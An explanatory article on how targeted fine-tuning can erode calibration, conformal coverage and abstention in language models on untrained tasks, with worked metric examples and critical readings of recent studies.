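# Why targeted fine-tuning can erode calibration and abstention elsewhere in a model

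## What are calibration and abstention, and what counts as damage to them?

Developers fine-tune a large language model for a particular job by training it further on examples from that job, such as medical exam questions or school mathematics. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output on every subject, so it can also reduce accuracy on other subjects. Separately, the model's confidence may become a less reliable guide to how far to trust an answer, and the model may become worse at declining to answer when it should.

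In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with no questions about general facts. They then tested the models on 1,032 unanswerable factual questions, such as "where are all aliens located?" The correct response was "I don't know", a phrase the prompt supplied. All four models gave this response less often than before the training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now gave it to 9% of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 1%.

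### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration, unlike accuracy, is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

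The confidence itself can come from two places. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability, so the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Token-probability confidence is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token in its answer. Because this product shrinks as answers get longer, researchers often take its $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Verbalized confidence is what the model writes when a prompt asks for it, as in "I am 80% sure". A model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other, so a finding about one signal does not carry over to the other. Someone using a chat window sees only the text, while a program that routes doubtful answers to a human may have access to the probabilities.

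Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and weights the gaps by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9 and gets 45 of them right, or 75%, so the gap is 0.15. It gives the other 40 at confidence 0.6 and gets 24 right, or 60%, so there is no gap. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The result depends somewhat on how the analyst sets the bins, and papers rarely justify that choice.

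The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

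The table shows how the three measures can diverge when the 100 answers above stay the same and only the confidence attached to them changes.

| Confidence on the 60 and the 40 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.60 (as first reported) | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 and 0.60 (matching the true rates) | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 throughout (the overall accuracy) | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |

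Lowering the reported confidence from 0.90 to 0.75 fixes the calibration without changing how the answers are ranked. Reporting 0.69 for every answer also brings the ECE to zero, but it removes the ranking, and only the Brier score and AUROC reflect that loss.

Real models show the same split between calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven open models for a letter answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, Gemma3-12B was right 89.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its stated confidence was nearly useless for picking out errors. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the same model had a far worse ECE (0.262) but a better AUROC (0.640).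 Shen also proves that any strictly increasing rescaling of confidence leaves AUROC unchanged, because it preserves the order of the answers and AUROC depends only on that order. Recalibrating this way after training can therefore bring stated confidence closer to actual accuracy, but it cannot make a model better at singling out its mistakes.

### Conformal coverage

Some systems return a set of candidate answers instead of a single answer with a confidence value. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the right answer at a rate fixed in advance, say 90%. The developer takes $n$ held-out questions with known answers and computes a score for each correct answer, commonly $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which is high when the model assigns the answer a low probability. The threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil / n$ quantile of those scores, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated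 error rate (0.1 here). For a new question, the set contains every option scoring at or below the threshold. Coverage is how often the set includes the right answer.

The guarantee holds even for a badly overconfident model, because the threshold adapts to whatever scores the model produces. It requires that the new questions resemble the held-out ones and that the model stays the same, and fine-tuning breaks the second condition. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) trained the small model Pythia-1.4B on SST-2, a sentiment task, and kept the old thresholds for its other tasks. Coverage on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 0.87 to 0.34, while accuracy changed by two points. Accuracy had little room to fall, since it started at 0.30, roughly what guessing gives with three possible labels. But a coverage of 0.34 means that about two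 in three sets lacked the right answer, when the guarantee allowed only one in ten.

Coverage has a blind spot of its own. A set that lists every option always contains the right one.

### Abstention

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer because the question has none or the model lacks the knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. Asking for the weight counts as abstaining. So does replying that nobody has yet chosen the host of the 2050 Olympics, or pointing out that George Orwell did not write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. Refusing to help with something dangerous does not count, because it is a different behaviour and is trained differently.

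The main measure is abstention recall, how often the model abstains on questions that call for it. Precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on such questions, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two.

A well-calibrated model can still fail to abstain when it should. Researchers usually measure calibration on questions with known answers, so a model can be right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence and still make up answers to unanswerable questions. Other models decline the unanswerable questions but overstate their confidence on the rest.

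### What the training rewards

Four terms cover most of the fine-tuning in this field.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to put high probability on each successive token of example answers. The objective does not depend on whether the model had any basis for those answers.

Preference tuning starts from judgments of which of two answers is better, so it rewards whatever the judges tend to like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict these judgments and then scores the answers of the model being tuned. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the judged pairs without a separate scoring model.

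In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates its own answers and is rewarded for those that an automatic checker marks correct. GRPO is a common algorithm for RLVR, but Shi, Zhao and Song used an older one, PPO. In their mathematics training, a correct solution received a reward of 1 and any other response, including "I don't know", received 0, so the model could earn a reward by guessing but not by declining to answer.

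LoRA is a way to carry out any of this training with fewer computing resources, and it doesn't determine what the training rewards. It freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. The MNLI coverage collapse came from LoRA training, so even this light a change can affect other tasks.

### What counts as damage elsewhere

Damage elsewhere means that a model performs worse after fine-tuning than before on an untrained task, one that the fine-tuning data did not cover. Both measurements must use the same questions, prompt and scoring. A poor score after fine-tuning is not enough to show damage, since the model may have scored just as poorly before, and neither is a comparison with a model of a different size and training history. Multi-task researchers use the term "negative transfer" when learning one task makes performance on another worse than it would otherwise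 have been.

*AbstentionBench* applies this standard by comparing two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from, and by testing Tülu 3, an open model series whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. For calibration, *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) uses verbalized confidence to compare Brier scores on TruthfulQA before and after tuning. In one setting, ordinary SFT raised the score by 14.7 points, which means calibration got worse. Fine-tuning can also improve calibration. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini to report its uncertainty, and both calibration and discrimination improved on subjects outside the training data. Accuracy stayed nearly the same, so a change in accuracy is unlikely to explain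 the improvement.

### What can pass for damage

Most comparisons are harder to interpret because ECE changes whenever accuracy changes. Suppose a model states 0.9 confidence for every answer. If fine-tuning lowers its accuracy on some untrained task from 85% to 70%, its ECE there rises from 0.05 to 0.20, even though its confidence hasn't changed. The user is still worse off, but the cause is forgotten knowledge rather than inflated confidence. Shen found this pattern across model sizes. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tasks, however often the model was right. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, accuracy on ARC rose from 33.7% to 91.8% and ECE fell from 0.497 to 0.023. ECE fell because accuracy rose toward a stated confidence that hardly varied, not because the larger models were more cautious.

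Answer format can also produce false readings. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) fine-tuned a model on opinion-poll questions with lettered options and then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. On almost all the topics plotted, recall fell and entropy rose, meaning that the model spread its probability more evenly over the options. The paper calls this a loss of general knowledge, but hypothesizes that training on letters confused the model about letters. If so, the same questions in free text might show much less harm. The order of the options can mislead as well. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started from, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a program that always chose the first letter would have scored 100%; after shuffling it scored 24.8%. Before shuffling, any fine-tuning that changed a model's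 tendency to choose the first letter would have looked like a change in knowledge.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models are worse calibrated than their base models with or without the chat template, the markup that frames a conversation. The template therefore does not fully explain the difference in calibration.

The "before" measurement can also be misleading. A model without instruction training may continue the text of a question instead of attempting the task, and its confidence then isn't confidence in an answer. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) addresses this by using two baselines, the untuned model and the model after one pass through the training data. It measures how well confidence ranks answers by quality across 216 combinations of task, model and confidence measure, testing on the same tasks it trains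 on. Confidence became significantly less informative in 43 combinations relative to the untuned model, but in only two relative to the model after one pass. Much of the apparent harm therefore either arose during the first pass or came from a baseline that was not really answering, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Calibration figures also depend on which questions are scored, and they usually cover only those the model attempts. Suppose a model answers 60 questions out of 100 at confidence 0.9, gets 54 right, and declines the rest. Its ECE is zero. After fine-tuning, it answers those 60 exactly as before but also tries the other 40, at confidence 0.6, and gets 10 right. Its ECE is now 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. The model has become worse at abstaining, but its calibration on the original 60 hasn't changed. Scoring only the questions that both versions attempted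 would separate the change in abstention from any change in calibration. Formatting failures can also change which questions are scored. Shen got a usable confidence figure from Llama3.2-1B on only 71.6% of questions.

Abstention recall is the easiest number to inflate, since a model that refuses everything scores 100%. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model that developers had tuned to abstain. The model's rate of correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. F1 does little to correct for over-refusal. On a test set with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, like the one in *Stick to What You Know* (2026), refusing everything gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 67. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar F1 for a real method.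 The study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a general question-answering set and compared ways to restore its lost abstention. On questions with false premises, one method reached an F1 of 67.05, against 56.51 with no repair. Yet it refused unanswerable questions only 2.28 points more often than answerable ones, compared with 23.34 points for the unrepaired model. Measured by that gap, the method removed most of the ability it was meant to restore.

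The questions about aliens in the opening case were all unanswerable, so the fall in refusals alone cannot show whether the models lost good judgment or a habit of refusing too much. The scoring also counted only the exact phrase "I don't know", so a model that explained in other words why the question has no answer would have failed. *AbstentionBench* avoids that problem by having another language model judge each response, though with some error, since the judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

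### Why developers seldom notice

Few developers publish the numbers that would reveal any of this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for recent releases in nine model families, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Every report gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gave a calibration figure. The earlier GPT-4 technical report did document how RLHF affected calibration, but later releases dropped the practice. The review is illustrative rather than complete, and laboratories may well measure calibration without publishing it. The extra work involved is unlikely to explain the omission, because calibration metrics need a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, and most current benchmarks already supply both. Open-ended writing is the exception, since nobody has settled what counts as a correct answer there,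 or what its probability would be. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the wider neglect to convention, and they think this neglect is partly responsible for the damage itself. Training improves what developers measure, so calibration, which generally goes unmeasured, can decay while accuracy rises.

Adding one calibration figure to each report would help, but less than it seems. Shen set confidence thresholds on ARC so that each model would keep its error rate within 20% on the questions it answered and defer the rest to a human. With the same thresholds on TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded that limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama3.1-8B answered 95.9% of the questions and got about half of those wrong. Rescaling confidence separately for each task brought Gemma3-12B from 12.6 points over the limit to 0.9, though it then answered only about a third of the questions.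 Llama3.1-8B stayed almost 30 points over because its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, which rescaling cannot change.

Both tests used the same model, with no fine-tuning in between. Only the questions differed, and TruthfulQA's were much harder. A developer who tunes a model on contract law and then checks its confidence on contract law, or on one general benchmark, therefore learns very little about how far to trust its confidence on drug doses.

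## Does supervised fine-tuning on one task upset confidence on others?

A confidence threshold can also fail because fine-tuning has changed the model. Shihab and colleagues, who found the coverage collapse on MNLI, have measured this most extensively. They used LoRA to train five open models, from Pythia-410M to Llama-3 8B, on eight sequences of tasks, with 10,000 examples per task. One sequence consisted of six short language tasks from the GLUE benchmark. Others moved from general question answering to law or medicine, from one news topic to the next, or through exam subjects of rising difficulty. For each task, they set a conformal threshold aimed at 90% coverage, kept it fixed while training continued, and measured coverage after each step.

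### Coverage fell further than accuracy

Over the seven of eight sequences that used tasks with fixed answer options, the models lost 20.6 points of coverage on average and between five and six points of accuracy. Shihab and colleagues put the typical ratio of coverage loss to accuracy loss at about 3.4 to 1, and coverage fell at least twice as far as accuracy in all 35 combinations of model and sequence. Llama-3 8B had the widest gap. Over one sequence of five tasks, its coverage dropped from 0.92 to 0.61, while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value.

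These averages mostly describe tasks the model had already trained on. For a run of Pythia-1.4B through six GLUE tasks, the paper reports every task's coverage after every step, which also shows the effect on tasks the model had not yet trained on. The six tasks are sentiment (SST-2), inference (MNLI and RTE), paraphrase (MRPC), grammar (CoLA), and judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). The table shows three of them and the average over all six.

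| Coverage of | Before training | After SST-2 | After MRPC | After CoLA | After MNLI | After QNLI | After RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| MRPC | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All six tasks | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

MNLI coverage collapsed after sentiment training but later rose again. Training on paraphrases, a different task from MNLI, brought it back to 0.70, and it reached 1.00 by the end, probably because the prediction sets had grown to include nearly every option.

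In this run, coverage was worse on tasks the model had not yet trained on (an average of 0.71 across 15 measurements) than on tasks it had trained on before the latest step (0.88, also across 15). Most of the measurements on untrained tasks come from the early steps, when coverage varied most, so the order of training may explain part of the difference.

One reason for caution about the headline ratio is that average coverage in this table ends at 0.93, slightly higher than it started. Yet Shihab and colleagues report a 15-point loss for the same model after the same sequence, averaged over three runs that typically differed by only one to three points. They call the run in the table representative, and it is hard to see how both figures can be right.

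As on MNLI, accuracy had little room to fall on QNLI and RTE. Both tasks offer two options, so random guessing would average 50%, and Pythia-1.4B began at 39% on QNLI and 49% on RTE. Llama-3 8B is a better test because a larger model probably had more accuracy to lose. Its coverage fell 27 points and its accuracy four in the law sequence, while in the medical sequence coverage fell 22 points and accuracy three.

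### How confidence can change while the answers stay the same

A model gives each option a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The largest logit determines the answer, and the gaps between the logits determine the confidence. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top option gets a probability of 0.67. Doubling all three logits raises that probability to 0.87 without changing the answer. The table also applies a conformal threshold of 2 to the score $-\log p$, which admits any option with a probability of at least 0.135.

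| Logits | Probabilities | Options in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 2 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 1 |

If the second option is correct, the model is wrong in every row, so its accuracy does not change. But the set contains the right answer in the first two rows and not in the third.

SFT tends to push logits apart. The loss on a training example is $-\log p$ of the correct answer. Suppose a model gives three options logits of 2, 1 and 0. Doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 if the top option is correct, but raises it from 1.41 to 2.14 if the second option is correct. Once the model gets most of its training examples right, larger logits lower the average loss. Only mistakes on the training data limit this growth. If the larger scale carries over to untrained tasks, the model becomes more confident there without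 becoming more accurate, and nothing in the training corrects it.

Shihab and colleagues tested whether shifting scores accounted for the lost coverage. For every task and step in the GLUE run, they measured how far the distribution of scores had moved, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves. This distance explained 89% of the variance in coverage change, while the change in accuracy explained 18%.

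The 89% is less impressive than it looks, because the two quantities are linked by definition. Write $s_\theta(x,y)$ for the score that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the correct answer, and $F_\theta$ for the cumulative distribution of those scores. Coverage at a fixed threshold $q$ is then $F_\theta(q)$, and after training changes the weights to $\theta'$,

$$|F_{\theta'}(q) - F_\theta(q)| \le \sup_t |F_{\theta'}(t) - F_\theta(t)|.$$

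The left side is the change in coverage and the right side is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Coverage cannot change unless the distribution of scores shifts, so a strong correlation was likely whatever caused the shift. The 18% is more useful to developers, because it means they would miss most of the coverage loss if they checked only accuracy.

Shihab and colleagues also propose that larger models lose more coverage because they produce sharper distributions, which a small update can shift further. Their results only partly fit this explanation. The two largest models lost the most, 24.6 points for Llama-3 8B and 22.1 for Mistral 7B. But the smallest, Pythia-410M, lost 20.7 points, more than either of the models with between one and two billion parameters.

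A change of scale can do this much damage without any training. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) used the same trained weights and questions throughout and varied only two settings for running a model. These were temperature, which divides the logits, so that a temperature of 0.5 doubles them, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. For eight small models run at a temperature of 0.5 on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, coverage was 0.902 when the threshold came from the same settings. With thresholds from the eleven other combinations of settings, coverage averaged 0.639 and was 0.508 in the worst case.

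That 26-point drop is larger than the average loss in the fine-tuning study. A model could therefore show a similar loss after fine-tuning without having forgotten anything. The drop varied by task, however. Average coverage fell only to 0.827 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and by a few points at most on a test of phone commands. With some combinations of settings, coverage rose above the target.

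### What resetting the threshold repairs

Methods that protect accuracy protected coverage much less. Shihab and colleagues tested ten of them with Llama-3 8B on the hardest sequence, which mixed law, exam difficulty and news topics. Some penalize changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, some reserve weights for each task, and some replay old examples. With ordinary training, the model lost 8.3 points of accuracy and 33.1 points of coverage. With the ten methods, it still lost 22.8 to 30.2 points of coverage. The best method, which replayed 5% of the earlier data, prevented four-fifths of the accuracy loss but less than a third of the coverage loss.

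Still, the methods that preserved accuracy best generally preserved coverage best too. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes a similar gap for verbalized confidence. It examined self-distillation, a training method meant to prevent forgetting, on models that learned first to use software tools and then to answer science questions. Accuracy held up, but the ECE after both stages was 0.513.

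Corrections made after training worked far better in the study by Shihab and colleagues:

| Correction | Coverage lost (points) |
|---|---|
| None, original threshold kept | 33.1 |
| One threshold, fitted on the latest task | 12.8 |
| Temperature scaling for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold, fitted on all tasks together | 5.6 |
| A new threshold for each task, from 200 examples | 1.8 |
| A new threshold for each task, from 1,000 fresh examples | 1.1 |

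Temperature scaling divides all of a task's logits by one number fitted to that task. It recovers about two-thirds of the loss, which suggests that much of the damage was a change of scale, as in the example with the doubled logits. Dividing by a single number cannot undo other changes, such as a new preference for one label over another. Pooling the tasks to set a shared threshold guarantees 90% coverage only on average, so coverage can be 98% on one task and 82% on another.

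In the most successful method, which Shihab and colleagues call calibration replay, the developer sets aside 200 labelled examples for each task and never trains on them. After every update, the developer scores these examples with the new model and uses the scores to compute a new threshold for each task. This does not change the weights, so accuracy stays the same. With 50 examples per task, a loss of 4.8 points remains, while 1,000 examples reduce it to 0.6. The method requires labelled examples for every task, so it cannot protect a task the developer did not anticipate.

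Shihab and colleagues conclude from this recovery that the trouble is "a stale-threshold problem rather than an irreparable loss of model capability". The recovery alone cannot establish that, because even a model guessing among three labels reaches 90% coverage if its sets contain 2.7 labels on average, though such sets are almost useless. The study does not report set sizes before and after training, which would show whether the model's probabilities were still informative.

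*Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026) sets out this trade-off in a theoretical analysis of models that many devices train together. Under its assumptions, reusing a threshold after an update reduces coverage by at most the sum of two error terms, one for the old model and one for the new. Computing a new threshold restores coverage, but any remaining error then makes the sets larger. The error terms depend on how well each model is trained for the questions at hand, so the bound guarantees little for a task outside the training data.

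### When lost coverage means overconfidence

A threshold can also fail because a model has become less confident. Suppose a model finds a task easy and gives most questions logits of 4, 0 and 0, with the correct option first. The correct option has a probability of 0.96, and the fitted threshold might admit only options above 0.9. If fine-tuning halves the logits, that probability falls to 0.79. No option passes, so every prediction set on these questions is empty and coverage collapses, even though the model still answers correctly.

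For MNLI, overconfidence is the more likely explanation. Pythia-1.4B was close to guessing among three labels, so a prediction set would contain the right label roughly in proportion to its size. Coverage of 0.87 would then need about 2.6 labels per set, and coverage of 0.34 about one. Before the sentiment training, the model therefore seems to have spread its probability over all three labels, as it should when its accuracy is near chance. Afterwards it put most of its probability on one label without becoming more accurate. Shihab and colleagues also observed jumps in ECE during this run, which were larger on tasks with more labels, such as MNLI.

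The other losses in the study could come from either cause, or from a mixture. Separating them takes measurements of confidence itself.

### Which way confidence moves

Fine-tuning a base model, one that has had no instruction training, usually raises its token-probability confidence. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, trained three base models on general instruction data and tested them on GlobalMMLU, which asks the same exam questions in 42 languages. ECE rose in all six combinations of model and training set. The largest rise was in Gemma2-2B, from 0.051 to 0.317, while its accuracy improved only from 32.6% to 37.2%. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE rose from 0.023 to about 0.07. In Yoruba, a language absent from the training data, the models became more confident but no more accurate.

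Huang and colleagues also repeated the training with label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for each correct token to slightly below 100%. The Gemma model's ECE was then 0.044, with almost the same accuracy. Since the data had not changed, the 100% target seems to have caused most of the overconfidence, as expected from the argument about growing logits. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, had already found worse calibration in several instruction-tuned open models, though they also identified settings where smoothing helps much less.

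Results were less consistent on a second benchmark, MMLU-ProX, where ECE rose for two of the models and fell slightly for Mistral-7B. These figures are doubtful because the entropy reported for Llama-3.1-8B before tuning implies an average confidence of at least 0.67, but its accuracy was 19%. An ECE of 0.143 is too low for that gap.

Other evidence of overconfidence is weaker or concerns a different signal. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B was more overconfident than the general Instruct version on two jargon tasks, but it compared released models with different training histories. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* found worse Brier scores for verbalized confidence on TruthfulQA, which suggests damage but doesn't show whether the models had become too confident or too hesitant.

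Within a single model, calibration can also worsen on one confidence signal and improve on the other. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their released instruction-tuned versions on three question sets. The ECE of token-probability confidence worsened in all nine comparisons, while the ECE of verbalized confidence improved in six. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, both versions of Llama-3.1-8B answered 82.2% correctly. The base model stated an average confidence of 49.2% and the tuned one 90.4%, which was much closer to its accuracy, so a rise in confidence can be an improvement. Released versions have usually been through preference tuning as well, so SFT alone may not explain these changes.

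Some models became less confident after fine-tuning. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) used LoRA to train seven models on 4,800 reading-comprehension questions in Arabic dialects. They then tested the models on 100 questions of the same kind in each of six other languages. Every question had four options, so entropy could range from 0 bits, with all the probability on one option, to 2 bits, with the probability spread evenly. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's entropy rose by 0.42 bits on average, while its accuracy barely changed, from 72.8% to 74.2%. Entropy also rose in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.1, but by less.

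It fell in the other three models. In GPT-OSS-120B it fell by 0.34 bits as accuracy rose from 45.3% to 78.8%. This model had done badly before training because the test required it to answer with a digit immediately. Letting it reason first, with no training, raised its accuracy more than the training did. Haj Ahmed and colleagues therefore attribute the gains to learning the answer format rather than to knowledge carried over from Arabic.

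The study describes the models that grew less confident as already well calibrated, but it measured entropy, not ECE, and its own figures contradict that description in at least one case. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's entropy on Amharic rose by 1.05 bits. The maximum is 2 bits, so its average before the training was at most 0.95 bits. For an average that low, the top option's average probability must have been at least 0.52, yet the model answered only 37% of the questions correctly. It was already overconfident in Amharic, and the Arabic training may well have improved its calibration. The study also changed only the language and kept the task the same, which is a smaller step than moving to a new task.

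*Confident in a Confidence Score* provides little evidence of whether fine-tuning makes confidence more or less informative on the trained task itself. It reports that confidence became less informative than in the untuned model in 112 of the 216 combinations tested, and more informative in 104. But several of its confidence measures run in opposite directions. A high token probability means confidence, whereas a high entropy means doubt, and the study appears to have scored both without reversing either. The results for the two are therefore near mirror images. For the model BART on translation, the score rose by 0.209 with token probability and fell by 0.208 with entropy, although both reflect much the same change. The same problem casts doubt on the 43 significant declines among the 112.

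Token probability alone became more informative in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Four of the five declines were on school mathematics. These figures concern only ranking, but the study's results for individual answers also cover the level of confidence. When Llama-3.1-8B trained on reading comprehension, confidence rose while quality fell on 51% of the test questions between the first pass through the data and the end of training. The reverse happened on 12%.

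Fine-tuning can therefore make a model overconfident or underconfident, though overconfidence in token probabilities is the most common form of damage. The direction may depend largely on how concentrated the model's probability was beforehand. The base models that Huang and colleagues trained had spread their probability almost evenly over the GlobalMMLU options, and fine-tuning concentrated it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already concentrated its probability, and further fine-tuning spread it out. This explanation is a conjecture, since the two studies differ in data, languages and training, but it would explain why a developer cannot fix the problem by lowering confidence by a standard amount. Doing so would have helped the Gemma model but hurt the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B that Proskurina and colleagues tested, whose average stated confidence on ARC-Easy was 60.4% although it was right 81.6%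 of the time.

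## Why does preference tuning make models overconfident?

Developers usually put a chat model through SFT and then preference tuning, so comparing the finished model with its base version cannot show which stage changed its confidence. In the best-known comparison of this kind, from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4's ECE on a subset of MMLU rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards. Lost knowledge is unlikely to have caused the increase, because the base and tuned models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried.

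The 0.074 probably understates the change, because OpenAI scored the probabilities of all four options, not only the chosen one. Suppose a model gives its top option 95%, splits the other 5% evenly, and is right 80% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 for the top option. Each of the other options gets 1.7% but is correct 6.7% of the time, a gap of 0.05. The average gap over all four is 0.075, half the gap for the top option. If GPT-4 followed this pattern, it was overconfident in its chosen answers by about 15 percentage points.

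OpenAI labelled the second plot "ppo", after the reinforcement learning algorithm, and many later papers attribute the change to RLHF. But the plots only compare the model before and after post-training, which also included supervised fine-tuning data, and OpenAI disclosed few details of the method.

### Which stage does the damage?

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, studied the effect of each training stage separately in LLaMA-7B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on instructions, then ran PPO with a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings of answers. After each stage, they measured ECE on general text, on names in Wikipedia passages, and on MMLU.

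Instruction tuning caused most of the loss of calibration. The loss was greater with Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, than with an equal number of examples written by volunteers, and it generally grew with more passes through the data. Training with LoRA largely prevented it. PPO then caused no significant further rise in ECE, which suggests that critics had blamed the wrong stage. However, Zhu and colleagues ran PPO with LoRA, which they had found to limit the loss, and started from a model that was already less calibrated. PPO without LoRA on a well-calibrated model might raise ECE more.

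Newer models show the same overall decline in calibration as GPT-4. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with their base versions on MMLU. ECE rose by 13.1 points on average, while accuracy improved by 3.7 points. The rise in ECE ranged from 2.2 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 32.2 in Gemma 3 4B, and using the chat template added another 2.7 on average. The study describes scoring all four options, as OpenAI did, but its figures are consistent with scoring only the top option. With the template, Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time and had an ECE of 0.42. Even if it had given every top answer 100%, its ECE over all four options would have been only 0.21. The figures are therefore comparable with the 15-point estimate for GPT-4, not with the published 0.074. They also cover all of post-training,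 so they don't show which stage caused the rise.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with SFT, GRPO and DPO, and tested them on the seven tasks the data covered. SFT cut the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable.

Their explanation rests on what each method optimizes. Suppose that on some type of question option A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, and the model cannot tell the cases apart. If it chooses A with probability $p$, its expected loss under SFT is

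$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$, the true rate. If a correct answer instead earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$. This is highest at $p = 1$, so the training favours certainty even though the model will be wrong 30% of the time. DPO depends only on how far the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one, so it does not hold the probability at the true rate either.

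This argument explains why SFT can improve calibration on the tasks it covers. It does not extend to other tasks, where SFT often raised ECE (see the previous section). Reinforcement learning does not always leave a model badly calibrated, either. Before any repair, GLM-4 9B had an ECE between 0.016 and 0.086 on the four classification tasks. Xie and colleagues note that nearly all modern models end their training with reinforcement learning. If GLM-4 did too, it was still well calibrated afterward.

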